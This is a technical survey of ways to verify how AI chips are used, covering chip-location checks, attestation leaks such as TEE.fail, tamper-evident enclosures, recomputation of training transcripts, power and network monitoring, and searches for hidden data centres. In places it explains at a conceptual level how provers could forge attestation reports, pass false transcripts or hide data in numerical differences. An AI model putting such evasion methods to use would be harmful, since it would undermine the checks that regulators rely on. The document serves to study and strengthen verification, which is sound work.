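- **Company attestations** that all the chips are accounted for. Despite the name, these are statements by people and not signed messages from hardware. They come from US-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries or others that the department considers reliable.
- **Location checks by ping**, using trusted landmark servers. To identify a particular chip, these would need a key that the owner can't copy.

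Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because "periodic" ones give owners time to move things.

Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require kill switches or location checks that need hardware changes. Petrie's security blocks, a kind of off-switch that needs new circuits, are therefore outside its requirements. The text also doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so it would give a verifier nothing there. It directs the department to study how vulnerable the mechanisms are to tampering and to estimate what defeating them at scale would cost. The $1,000 interposer used in TEE.fail already provides a partial answer for schemes that rely on keys in server processors.

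The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. That bill doesn't depend on chip security, because it would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

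Nvidia has meanwhile begun to impose checks itself. On 30 November, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research group Epoch AI.

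According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on the customer's server to collect operating data from the GPUs and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs also provide cryptographic attestation of their identity and configuration, but the tool does not include this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the service infers GPU locations from the server data and communication delays.

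For Hopper, then, the tool relies largely on honest reports from a server that the customer controls. On the newer chips, it relies on the GPU's attestation key staying secret. Attestation alone would not rule out a genuine report forwarded from another machine, as in the TEE.fail demonstration. A timed challenge that the GPU had to sign would limit how far away that machine could be, but Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement will start. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites and has not disclosed penalties for noncompliance.

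Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company that rents accelerators in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. Enforcing them requires finding out who is using a chip, which neither a signal delay nor a GPU's identity certificate can show.

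## Hardware changes that would make attestation hold against the owner

Owners can forge attestation reports because today's servers leave secrets within their reach, mostly in memory modules that anyone who has the machine can tap. A verifier could immediately start accepting reports only from machines in guarded places. Putting the secrets out of the owner's reach would be a more thorough remedy, but it requires new chips or enclosures that would take years to develop and install.

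### Lists of approved machines

After TEE.fail, some blockchain networks that rely on TEEs began to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. zkVerify (2025) describes a public registry kept by Proof of Cloud, an alliance to which zkVerify belongs. The registry links the hardware identities in Intel's and AMD's attestation reports to data centres that the alliance has verified. Members audit machines and visit sites, several members must approve each entry, and nobody can remove an entry. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which users list the individual processors they know to be in secure places and withhold secrets from all others.

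Intel's approach is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named organisation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a draft format. The verifier reads the machine's identity from its attestation report, finds a statement with the same identity and checks the signature. The signer is the owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager, not Intel, so the statement is only as trustworthy as that signer. Intel's software makes statements valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke an individual statement.

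Neither approach closes a leak, but both suit cloud customers who are willing to trust the hosting provider. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum network, accepts that this trust is necessary. Its *Mind the Gap* proposes combining two sources of trust, one from the chip manufacturer and one from the data centre operator. In compute-use reporting, the data centre operator is the prover, so the second source is the same party whose claims are being checked.

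The lists would be more useful to a verifier if someone other than the owner signed them. Intel's format allows this, so a treaty inspectorate could examine each server and sign a statement for it. But an attack like TEE.fail takes minutes per server, and the statement would not show whether someone had attacked the server after the visit. The inspectorate would have to guard or monitor the machines for as long as it relied on them.

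A verifier would also have to watch for resets. Bronk and colleagues explain that an operator can reset a machine's SGX keys, which gives it a new identity, so all earlier ownership statements no longer apply. They recommend doing this when a machine changes hands. A verifier who counted machines by this identity could count the same one twice, so each machine would also need a physical mark, such as a numbered seal.

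### Bringing back fresh ciphertext

A more lasting remedy is to bring back the counters and integrity tree of the first version of SGX, so that the ciphertext changes with every write and the processor detects when someone restores old data.

Take a memory of four blocks whose counters are at 5, 2, 9 and 1. Each block has a check value, which the processor calculates from the block's ciphertext, address and counter using a secret key. Further check values cover the counters:

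- Left = check(5, 2)
- Right = check(9, 1)
- Top = check(Left, Right), which never leaves the processor chip

When a program writes to the first block, the block's counter rises to 6, and the processor recalculates Left and Top. Suppose the owner then uses an interposer to restore the old block, check value, counter and Left. These all agree with one another, but combining the old Left with Right gives the old Top. This doesn't match the new Top stored in the processor, so the processor detects the substitution.

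The integrity mode on Intel's newer servers has a check value for each block but no counters or tree, so an old block restored with its check value would still pass the check.

The full protection uses a lot of memory. The figures below assume that every 64 bytes of data need an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value, and that each tree node covers eight below it.

| Protected memory | Counters | Check values for blocks | Tree | Total |
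|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB | 9 MB | 137 MB |
| 1 TB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 18 GB | 274 GB |

The slowdown depends on how often the processor already has the necessary counters and nodes in its cache. If it had none of them, a single read from the larger memory could require 12 further reads. At 100 nanoseconds each, one after another, the whole operation would take 1.3 microseconds instead of 0.1. Delays that long would be rare in real programs, because the processor would keep the upper levels of the tree in its cache. Programs that jump around in memory would still slow down more than those that read it in order.

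A reporting scheme may not need this protection for the whole terabyte. The monitoring program and Intel's signing enclaves should fit easily within 512 MB, and 137 MB is little memory on a large server. A processor with a small fresh region and a large deterministic one could therefore protect the keys with little overhead. The verifier's confidential tests would still be in the large region if they involved a large model. Chuang and colleagues say that combining the old guarantees with large memories needs more research. Either version would require new processors, since Intel can't change the encryption engine in existing ones.

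*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates how much computing power an H100 accelerator would need to encrypt and authenticate data with a common method. Protecting all traffic to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory would take the equivalent of about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for NVLink traffic and 0.5 per cent for traffic to the main processor. These order-of-magnitude estimates don't include an integrity tree. Dedicated circuits might reduce the overhead.

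Encryption that produces fresh ciphertext on every write would stop the ciphertext attacks, including those that use a device on the memory bus, and an integrity tree would stop attacks that restore old data. The host could still see which addresses a program uses, interrupt it after each instruction and read the available counters. Better memory encryption would also not stop the root seed of AMD's Milan processors from leaking, because the leak comes from inside the chip.

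### A separate chip for the keys

Weak memory encryption matters less for attestation if the signing keys never enter external memory, as on AMD's servers. A separate security chip with its own memory and a hardened case could give other servers the same protection.

Such devices already exist for banking and similar uses. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about the devices' physical defences, and Petrie and Aarne don't know how well they would resist an attack by a state.

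A secure signing chip can still sign a false measurement, because it receives the measurement from the main processor. If the two communicate across a circuit board, the owner might be able to alter the measurement on the way. AMD avoids this by putting both on the same silicon, but then the verifier has to rely on a complex chip that may have other flaws, as Milan did.

The monitoring program's connection key could also leak. The security chip could store this key too, but the program would need to prove that its requests to use the key were genuine. Any password or second key it used for this would be in ordinary memory and could also leak. Running the monitoring program on the security chip would solve this if the chip could observe the AI work.

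### FlexHEG: the monitor and the accelerator in one enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for making attestation hold against the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that contains one or more AI chips, all their memory and a small "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves an AI chip passes through this processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state.

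This design would close several leaks. The memory has no exposed slot for an interposer, and the owner's hypervisor doesn't control the guarantee processor, so it can't single-step the monitoring program or track its memory pages. The owner could still measure the enclosure's power use, so Petrie and Aarne require the guarantee processor to do its cryptography without revealing secrets through power or timing.

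The guarantee processor checks a claim inside the enclosure and signs only the conclusion. For example, it could certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train without disclosing the number it took. Verifiers would then not have to choose between coarse readings that reveal little about the work and fine ones that expose the prover's methods. Ideally, the guarantee processor would be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. If one per cent of the declared operations were false, 500 random checks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false operation.

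Large training runs need many enclosures, which would form an encrypted cluster in four steps.

1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains its partners' public keys, either from a local list or from an outside body whose approval it needs.
3. It creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to its approved partners.
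4. The partners decrypt the key and use it to read the data they receive.

With outside approval, the verifier would know which devices belonged to a run before it started, which ordinary attestation reports don't show. Using one key per sender is efficient when a device sends the same data to many others, but someone who broke into one device could read, and perhaps imitate, the traffic of every device whose key it held. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices also periodically sign a hash of their past traffic with a private key they don't share.

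The most practical way to add this to existing designs may be to replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because data centres can already fit cards from different manufacturers. However, GPUs joined by NVLink can exchange data without the network card, and Nvidia's newer systems join 72 GPUs this way. If a data centre with 10,000 accelerators hides one per cent of its work, that work needs the equivalent of only 100 accelerators, so much of its traffic might never pass through a network card. The card could also read the GPUs' memory directly, but a skilled owner might falsify the readings in transit, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing blocked such access when Petrie and Aarne were writing.

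### What happens when someone opens the box

The wall of the enclosure could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes, with a battery to keep them running when the power is off.

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases its secrets, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it or permanently changing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep the detection system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. For reporting, each device could regularly send a message confirming that it has detected no intrusion, and the verifier would investigate any device that stopped sending it.

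Heat makes AI chips hard to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and every opening for air or liquid is also a possible way in for an attacker. One option is to keep the cooling liquid inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit at the wall. O'Gara and colleagues note that anti-tamper techniques haven't been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also states that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

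A larger enclosure, such as a whole server rack, would be quicker to design because it wouldn't have to fit closely around each chip. But a single breach would expose every chip inside, and something inside would be more likely to need repair. Spare chips could keep the system working after a few failures without anyone having to open the enclosure.

The proposal's designers concede that it isn't ready to withstand a determined state. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. The first chips would also come from factories that no international body had inspected.

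Ansari considers an enclosed guarantee processor easier to harden than security circuits spread across a chip, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Ansari also says that published work hasn't addressed how much passing all the chip's traffic through it would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne's estimates of 3 per cent and 0.5 per cent cover only the encryption.

### Open designs and keys from the hardware itself

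An enclosure protects against the owner, but the verifier may also distrust the manufacturer. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that starts it securely and provides its identity. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending one of them into a guarantee processor. Its manufacturer could publish the whole design without revealing how the accelerator works. Rival governments could each examine the design, then scan randomly chosen finished chips and compare them with it.

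Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to make a hidden back door less useful. One is to run the monitoring logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure should make it easier to inspect, and users can rearrange its circuits without changing what the circuits do, so a saboteur can't predict where a particular function will be. The other is to include guarantee processors from three manufacturers and follow the majority. A dishonest manufacturer would then need a second one's help to approve a false report.

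Physically unclonable functions derive a key from random variations in each device, which addresses the worry that the vendor has kept copies of the keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the conductive mesh in the enclosure wall as such a function. Cutting the mesh would change the measurements that produce the key and so destroy it, with no need for a battery or an alarm.

Deriving the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure would probably still need active sensors. Once the device has derived the key, an attacker with fine enough probes might read it from the internal wiring. Destroying the key also doesn't necessarily stop the accelerator from working. If the key only unlocked firmware identical on every device, one leaked copy of that firmware could be enough to run them all.

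### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can resist even highly motivated states. Ansari argues for the lower, tamper-evident standard.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side wants the hardware to do. Petrie and Aarne say that tamper evidence is sufficient for verification, but that promises about future use need an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. An owner who openly abandons an agreement doesn't care if inspectors later find a broken seal. A compute-use report describes work already done, and a prover who sends false reports presumably wants to avoid detection, so tamper evidence seems sufficient for these reports.

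Whether inspecting for tampering is enough depends on how many devices the prover needs to alter. Petrie and Aarne argue that tampering with a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be difficult to hide, even though attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. But a prover might alter only a small share, such as 100 out of 10,000. If inspectors examined 300 accelerators at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered device. If they recognised only half of the altered devices they examined, their chance of finding any would fall to about 78 per cent. Those are decent odds for the verifier, provided that the inspectors choose the devices and the prover can't swap them beforehand.

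In the same example, the undeclared work reaches the treaty threshold after 116 days, so an annual inspection could come months too late. The verifier would accept reports from the altered devices until the inspectors arrived. An enclosure that erases its signing key would shorten this delay, at least against attackers its sensors can detect. A false alarm would be much less expensive if the enclosure erased the key than if it destroyed the chip.

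Ansari recommends different hardware for different settings. A national regulator with cooperative companies could start with the performance counters already on their chips, and enclosed guarantee processors could follow where the verifier needs more assurance.

### How long it would take

The available estimates differ mainly in whether the security hardware is part of a new chip or an addition to an existing one.

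| Change | Development | Time to spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanisms, in the CNAS estimate that Ansari cites | 18 months to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |
| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| FlexHEG added through firmware or replacement parts | Included in total | Included in total | 2 to 4 years |
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators | 1 to 3 years | Not estimated | Not estimated |

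The last three rows come from Petrie and Aarne. The time to spread is long because older accelerators remain useful for several years after a new generation appears. The shorter estimate for replacement parts assumes they are easy to integrate. If they aren't, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the features in. A project that began in January 2027 and took as long as the first row suggests would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

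Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large installations by 2027. The one prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution, which provides useful evidence about a workload but doesn't test the enclosure or the encrypted clusters. In April 2026, Ansari noted that on-chip metering still lacked functional prototypes. Progress in 2025 and 2026 was mostly in registries and software for identifying machines, including the Proof of Cloud registry and Intel's tools for ownership statements.

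Petrie and Aarne propose an outside research programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. Its four parts would develop the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks. Their estimates for these parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them into one system. Even if the programme succeeded, installing the result would require considerable cooperation from chip designers or data centre operators.

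Governments may have limited time to secure that cooperation. Ansari argues that they can require such features only while a few companies make the advanced chips, and expects that period to last about as long as the hardware takes to develop and spread.

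## Verification that does not depend on secrets in the prover's chips

If the prover has extracted every key from its own machines, its signed reports are no stronger evidence than unsigned ones. The verifier can still check whether the declared work happened as described by repeating some of it on other hardware. This can't reveal jobs that the prover didn't declare, so the verifier also needs measurements from outside the chips.

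### Commit, sample and recompute

The approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that developers keep a training transcript, a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat any part of a training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) specified that the transcript should contain the training data in the order of use, the settings and code, and a series of snapshots of the model's weights. Developers already save such snapshots routinely during large runs.

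Each pair of consecutive snapshots marks off a segment of the run. The check has five steps.

1. During the run, the prover hashes each segment's data, settings and snapshots and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. Once the prover has committed to these hashes, the verifier picks some segments at random.
3. The prover delivers the files for those segments to a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks the files against the hashes.
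4. The cluster starts from the first snapshot of each segment, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the second snapshot.
5. The cluster tells the verifier which segments passed.

The order of the first two steps matters because a prover who knew in advance which segments the verifier would choose could run those honestly and invent the rest.

For inference, the entries are prompts and answers instead of segments, and there may be millions of them. A tree of hashes keeps the commitment small. The prover hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. To show later that an entry was in a list of a million, the prover reveals the entry and about 20 hashes, from which the verifier can recalculate the final hash. Gloria Z suggests this method for auditing encrypted traffic in and out of a data centre.

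None of these steps relies on a secret in the prover's chips. An ordinary laptop could compute the hashes, and a stolen attestation key wouldn't help a false segment pass verification. Shavit's full proposal did rely on the chips' firmware, which would occasionally save the weights held in memory for inspectors to compare with the transcripts. An owner who could replace the firmware could defeat that check.

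### How many segments to check

Let f be the fraction of segments that are false. A randomly chosen segment is true with probability 1 − f, and k randomly chosen segments are all true with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the verifier samples 300, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the prover.

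| Share of segments that are false | Samples needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The chance of finding a false segment does not depend on the total number of segments, provided the total is much larger than the sample, so checking a large inference service takes relatively little compute. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a service that processes two trillion tokens a day, or roughly 330 million requests of average length. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96 per cent chance of finding one.

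Training takes more computation to check because each segment is larger. A 100-day run on 10,000 accelerators could be divided into 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes each. Repeating 300 of them would take 3 per cent of the original computation, or 300 accelerators running for 100 days. If the run were divided into 100,000 shorter segments, repeating 300 would take only 30 accelerators over the same period, but the prover would have to store ten times as many snapshots. For a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, that means 14 petabytes instead of 1.4, not counting the other values that training software needs to resume.

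The formula also assumes that every false segment fails when the cluster repeats it. If some pass, the chance of detection falls, as it does when inspectors overlook some altered accelerators.

### False transcripts that pass

A prover may be able to write a false transcript that still passes when the training is repeated, because more than one sequence of training steps can lead to the same final weights. Shavit described this problem in 2023 without solving it. Researchers had already deceived an earlier scheme of this type by choosing convenient starting weights or constructing artificial training data. Choi and colleagues remove those choices by requiring the prover to commit in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

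A prover might also invent a modest share of the snapshots and hope that the verifier samples others. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test cheap enough to run on every segment. It relies on the fact that a model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this as

memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on the data item

Loss measures prediction error. If the average loss is 3.00 on unseen text and 2.95 on text from segment 8, the memorisation score is 0.05. In an honest transcript, the score for segment 8 should peak in the snapshot taken right after that segment and then fall. An invented snapshot is unlikely to show this peak.

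Choi and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of open models. It was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging, though both are tiny by current standards. Their checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the original run's computation.

They don't claim that the checks are provably secure, and they accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a transcript that misstates only a few data items. This hardly matters if the verifier wants to know how many operations a run used, but it could matter a great deal if the rule forbids training on a small, dangerous dataset. Baker and colleagues still list tests for deceptive code and data among the main open problems for this kind of verification.

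### When honest runs disagree

Repeating a computation on different hardware often gives slightly different numbers, even if nobody has cheated. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. An accelerator adds millions of numbers in an order that depends on its circuits, its software and the size of the job.

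One solution is to allow a small difference. For a training segment, Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the reported and recomputed final weights by the average distance that the two computations moved the weights. If training moved the weights by 10 units and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1 per cent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer false segments but rejects more honest ones. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a paper on complex AI workflows, focuses on this choice. Taking more samples can't correct a threshold that accepts false work.

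For language models, the verifier can make the comparison much stricter by controlling the randomness. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, but someone who knows the random seed can predict nearly every choice. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this to compare a provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model. They tried to detect a provider that had secretly compressed the weights to four bits each. With at most 300 output tokens, the test scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

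Even a small tolerance leaves the prover some freedom. Cankaya warns that a prover could hide messages in the apparently random differences, or use them to conceal modified software that does extra work. Cankaya's alternative is to reproduce every bit. In tests on Nvidia GPUs with two common inference programs, repeated runs matched exactly as long as the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The prover would need to record:

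- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- how the software divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom routines
- how many requests the GPU processed together at each step, known as the batch size

Most of these stay constant while a service runs, and recording the batch size takes one extra number per step.

With this information, the verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In a test of one attention block, a central component of a language model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values. Cankaya's figures imply that checking 3,200 requests a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least 30 if the program also imitates the GPU's rounding. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, also aim to let an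 auditor repeat GPU computations on an ordinary processor.

Exact recomputation can also reveal some undeclared work. If the prover adds an unreported request to a batch, the rounding of the declared answers may change. But in Cankaya's experiments, batch size stopped affecting how the GPU processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt in the usage data Cankaya cites has 5,400. The effect was more reliable when the model was generating its answers. It disappears if the prover uses software that gives the same result at every batch size. A verifier might therefore forbid such software, even though it makes recomputation simpler.

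Cankaya did not test training, which uses more of the routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Routines with a predictable order exist, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using them for its V4 models. Until someone demonstrates exact recomputation for a large training run, verifiers will probably have to allow a tolerance when they check training.

### The cluster both sides trust

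The trusted cluster needs the prover's actual weights, data and code, because it can't repeat the work using only the hashes that identify those files. The prover would therefore be handing over its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to future work and assume that the verifier can see this information and will keep it safe, which rival states could not assume.

Shavit proposes an air-gapped cluster, one with no connection to outside networks. The prover must be sure that the verifier cannot copy the files, and the verifier must be sure that the prover cannot change the results. Both would therefore need to inspect the hardware, approve the software and help guard the building. The cluster should erase the files after each check and release only the verdict. Three hundred pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most 300 bits, or about 38 bytes, far too little to reveal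 a model. A detailed error report for each segment could disclose much more.

The same cluster could run the verifier's confidential tests on the prover's model, out of reach of the prover's hypervisor.

TEEs could provide an extra layer of protection inside the cluster, where both sides guard the machines. They give much less assurance on the prover's premises. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which a client reruns blocks of training or inference inside a TEE, so that the provider's model stays private. Gloria Z suggests rerunning challenged work in confidential virtual machines. If the prover owns the TEE, a leaked key would let the prover forge the result of the check.

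Nobody has yet built a cluster that two rival states both trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call building one "a tall order". Exact emulation could make the task easier for inference, because a few dozen ordinary processors are simpler to inspect than hundreds of AI accelerators. The processors could also come from a manufacturer with no connection to the prover.

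### Work missing from the list

If the prover submits 10,000 true segments and secretly runs another job, the fraction of false segments is zero, so the formula gives a detection probability of 1 − 1^k = 0. The verifier could repeat all 10,000 segments without finding anything wrong.

Compute accounting tries to deal with this by checking whether the declared jobs leave enough time for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If the verifier confirms that declared jobs took 237,600 of them, 2,400 remain unexplained, or 1 per cent. In Gloria Z's example, that share is enough to cross the treaty threshold.

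The verifier also has to know how long the declared jobs should have taken. A prover with more efficient software than it declares could finish early and use the remaining time for undeclared work. If the verifier's estimates are wrong by 5 per cent, 12,000 chip-hours a day are in doubt, five times as many as the hidden job needs. Baker and colleagues identify better estimates of the speed and power use of AI workloads as an open research problem.

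### Power meters and workload classifiers

A data centre already has electricity meters, and the prover can't fake an independent meter's readings by extracting keys from its chips. Power use is good evidence that chips declared idle are running, but weaker evidence of what they are running. Ansari reports that BLOOM, an open language model, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so a job of that size would make up only 1.5 per cent of the total. If the job replaced declared work on the same chips, the total might barely change.

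Classifiers use patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity to identify the type of work being run. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy for recognising AI training, but that figure comes from cooperative settings. Even if a classifier were that accurate in a real inspection, both for undeclared training runs and for legitimate jobs, it could raise more false alarms than correct ones. If ten of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training runs, it would flag nine or ten of them and about 50 legitimate jobs. The verifier could use the flags to decide what to examine next, but a flag alone would be weak grounds for accusing the prover.

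Deliberate evasion would probably make the results worse, but it had not been systematically tested when Ansari wrote in April 2026. Ansari also found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since begun collecting suitable data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 and cites a dataset that includes training episodes hidden within declared inference. Measuring one GPU directly should reveal much more than metering a whole building, but a verifier would need trustworthy sensors on thousands of GPUs.

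Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads by their power draw will be difficult when the prover is a state. They think temporary access to the prover's code would help, because the verifier could run known workloads on the actual machines and learn the power pattern of each. That access would require the prover to reveal more, and frequent power readings can themselves expose training methods.

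### Network taps and bandwidth limits

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would hash the traffic, and the hashes and underlying data would later go to a secure cluster that the verifier trusts. The verifier would not see the data directly.

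Having a secure cluster check the data leaving the building doesn't stop a secret training run inside, but it makes it harder to get the resulting model out. The cluster has to check that the traffic consists of the declared answers, because limiting its volume would not be enough. A busy service that sends 1,000 answers a second, each with 600 tokens of about four bytes, produces roughly 207 gigabytes a day. If a prover could hide other data in 1 per cent of that, sending out a 140-gigabyte model would take about 68 days. Recomputing the answers exactly would leave little room for hidden data. A prover that only wanted to use the secret model inside the building might not need to send it out.

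A verifier could look for the secret run itself by using taps between the accelerators to capture the numbers they exchange. Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions of this approach would require new hardware around the chips. The approach also needs a way to prove from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared workload, which they list as an unsolved problem.

Scher and Thiergart think physically limiting the connections is more promising. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast internal connections but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text but not the updates that accelerators exchange during training. At 2.4 megabytes a second, which is enough for the 1,000 answers above, a 140-gigabyte update would take 16 hours to send, while a training step in the earlier 80-layer example takes 2.4 seconds.

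The right size for a group depends on the limit the verifier wants to enforce. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 128 chips working alone at full speed would reach 10^24 operations in 90 days and 10^26 in almost 25 years. Bandwidth limits therefore suit the higher threshold much better, although new distributed training methods that exchange less data could weaken them.

### Testing what is in memory

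A memory-residency challenge checks whether a chip holds the data the prover claims it holds, such as the declared model's weights. The verifier sends an unpredictable question whose answer depends on that data and requires an almost immediate reply. Gloria Z explains that a GPU without the data in its own fast memory could not respond in time.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read all of it in about 25 milliseconds. If 8 gigabytes of the declared data were stored elsewhere, fetching them at 40 gigabytes a second would take 200 milliseconds. The verifier could measure that difference. It could also query every declared chip at the same moment to prevent one chip from answering for several. A stolen key doesn't help because the test depends on having the data and responding quickly.

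The challenge shows only what was in memory at that moment, so the verifier would have to repeat it at random times. It also can't detect unreported requests to the declared model, because those requests use weights that are supposed to be in memory. Gloria Z reports no measurements of how well such challenges work on current accelerators.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

All these checks require the verifier to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. These simple methods require access to the buildings but no new hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors and only three include rerunning declared work.

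Inspectors can't count chips in a building they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a hidden facility would have to be for the verifier to find it. The detection results in the table below are theirs, and the times assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed.

| Facility size | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
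| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | A large cooling plant, unusual for the size of building |
| 1,000 H100s | 11.6 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 116 days | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

One classifier for satellite images found every data centre in its test sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed every one below. Even large data centres might escape detection if they are deliberately concealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A treaty limit of 10^24 operations is therefore far too low for a verifier to enforce by looking for buildings.

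Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, since only a few companies make the advanced ones. This works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Finding those would depend heavily on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

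### Three ways to combine the checks

Baker and colleagues combine the methods into six layers. One uses security features in the AI chips, one uses network taps, and one uses analogue sensors such as power meters together with recomputation. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to verify compliance by itself.

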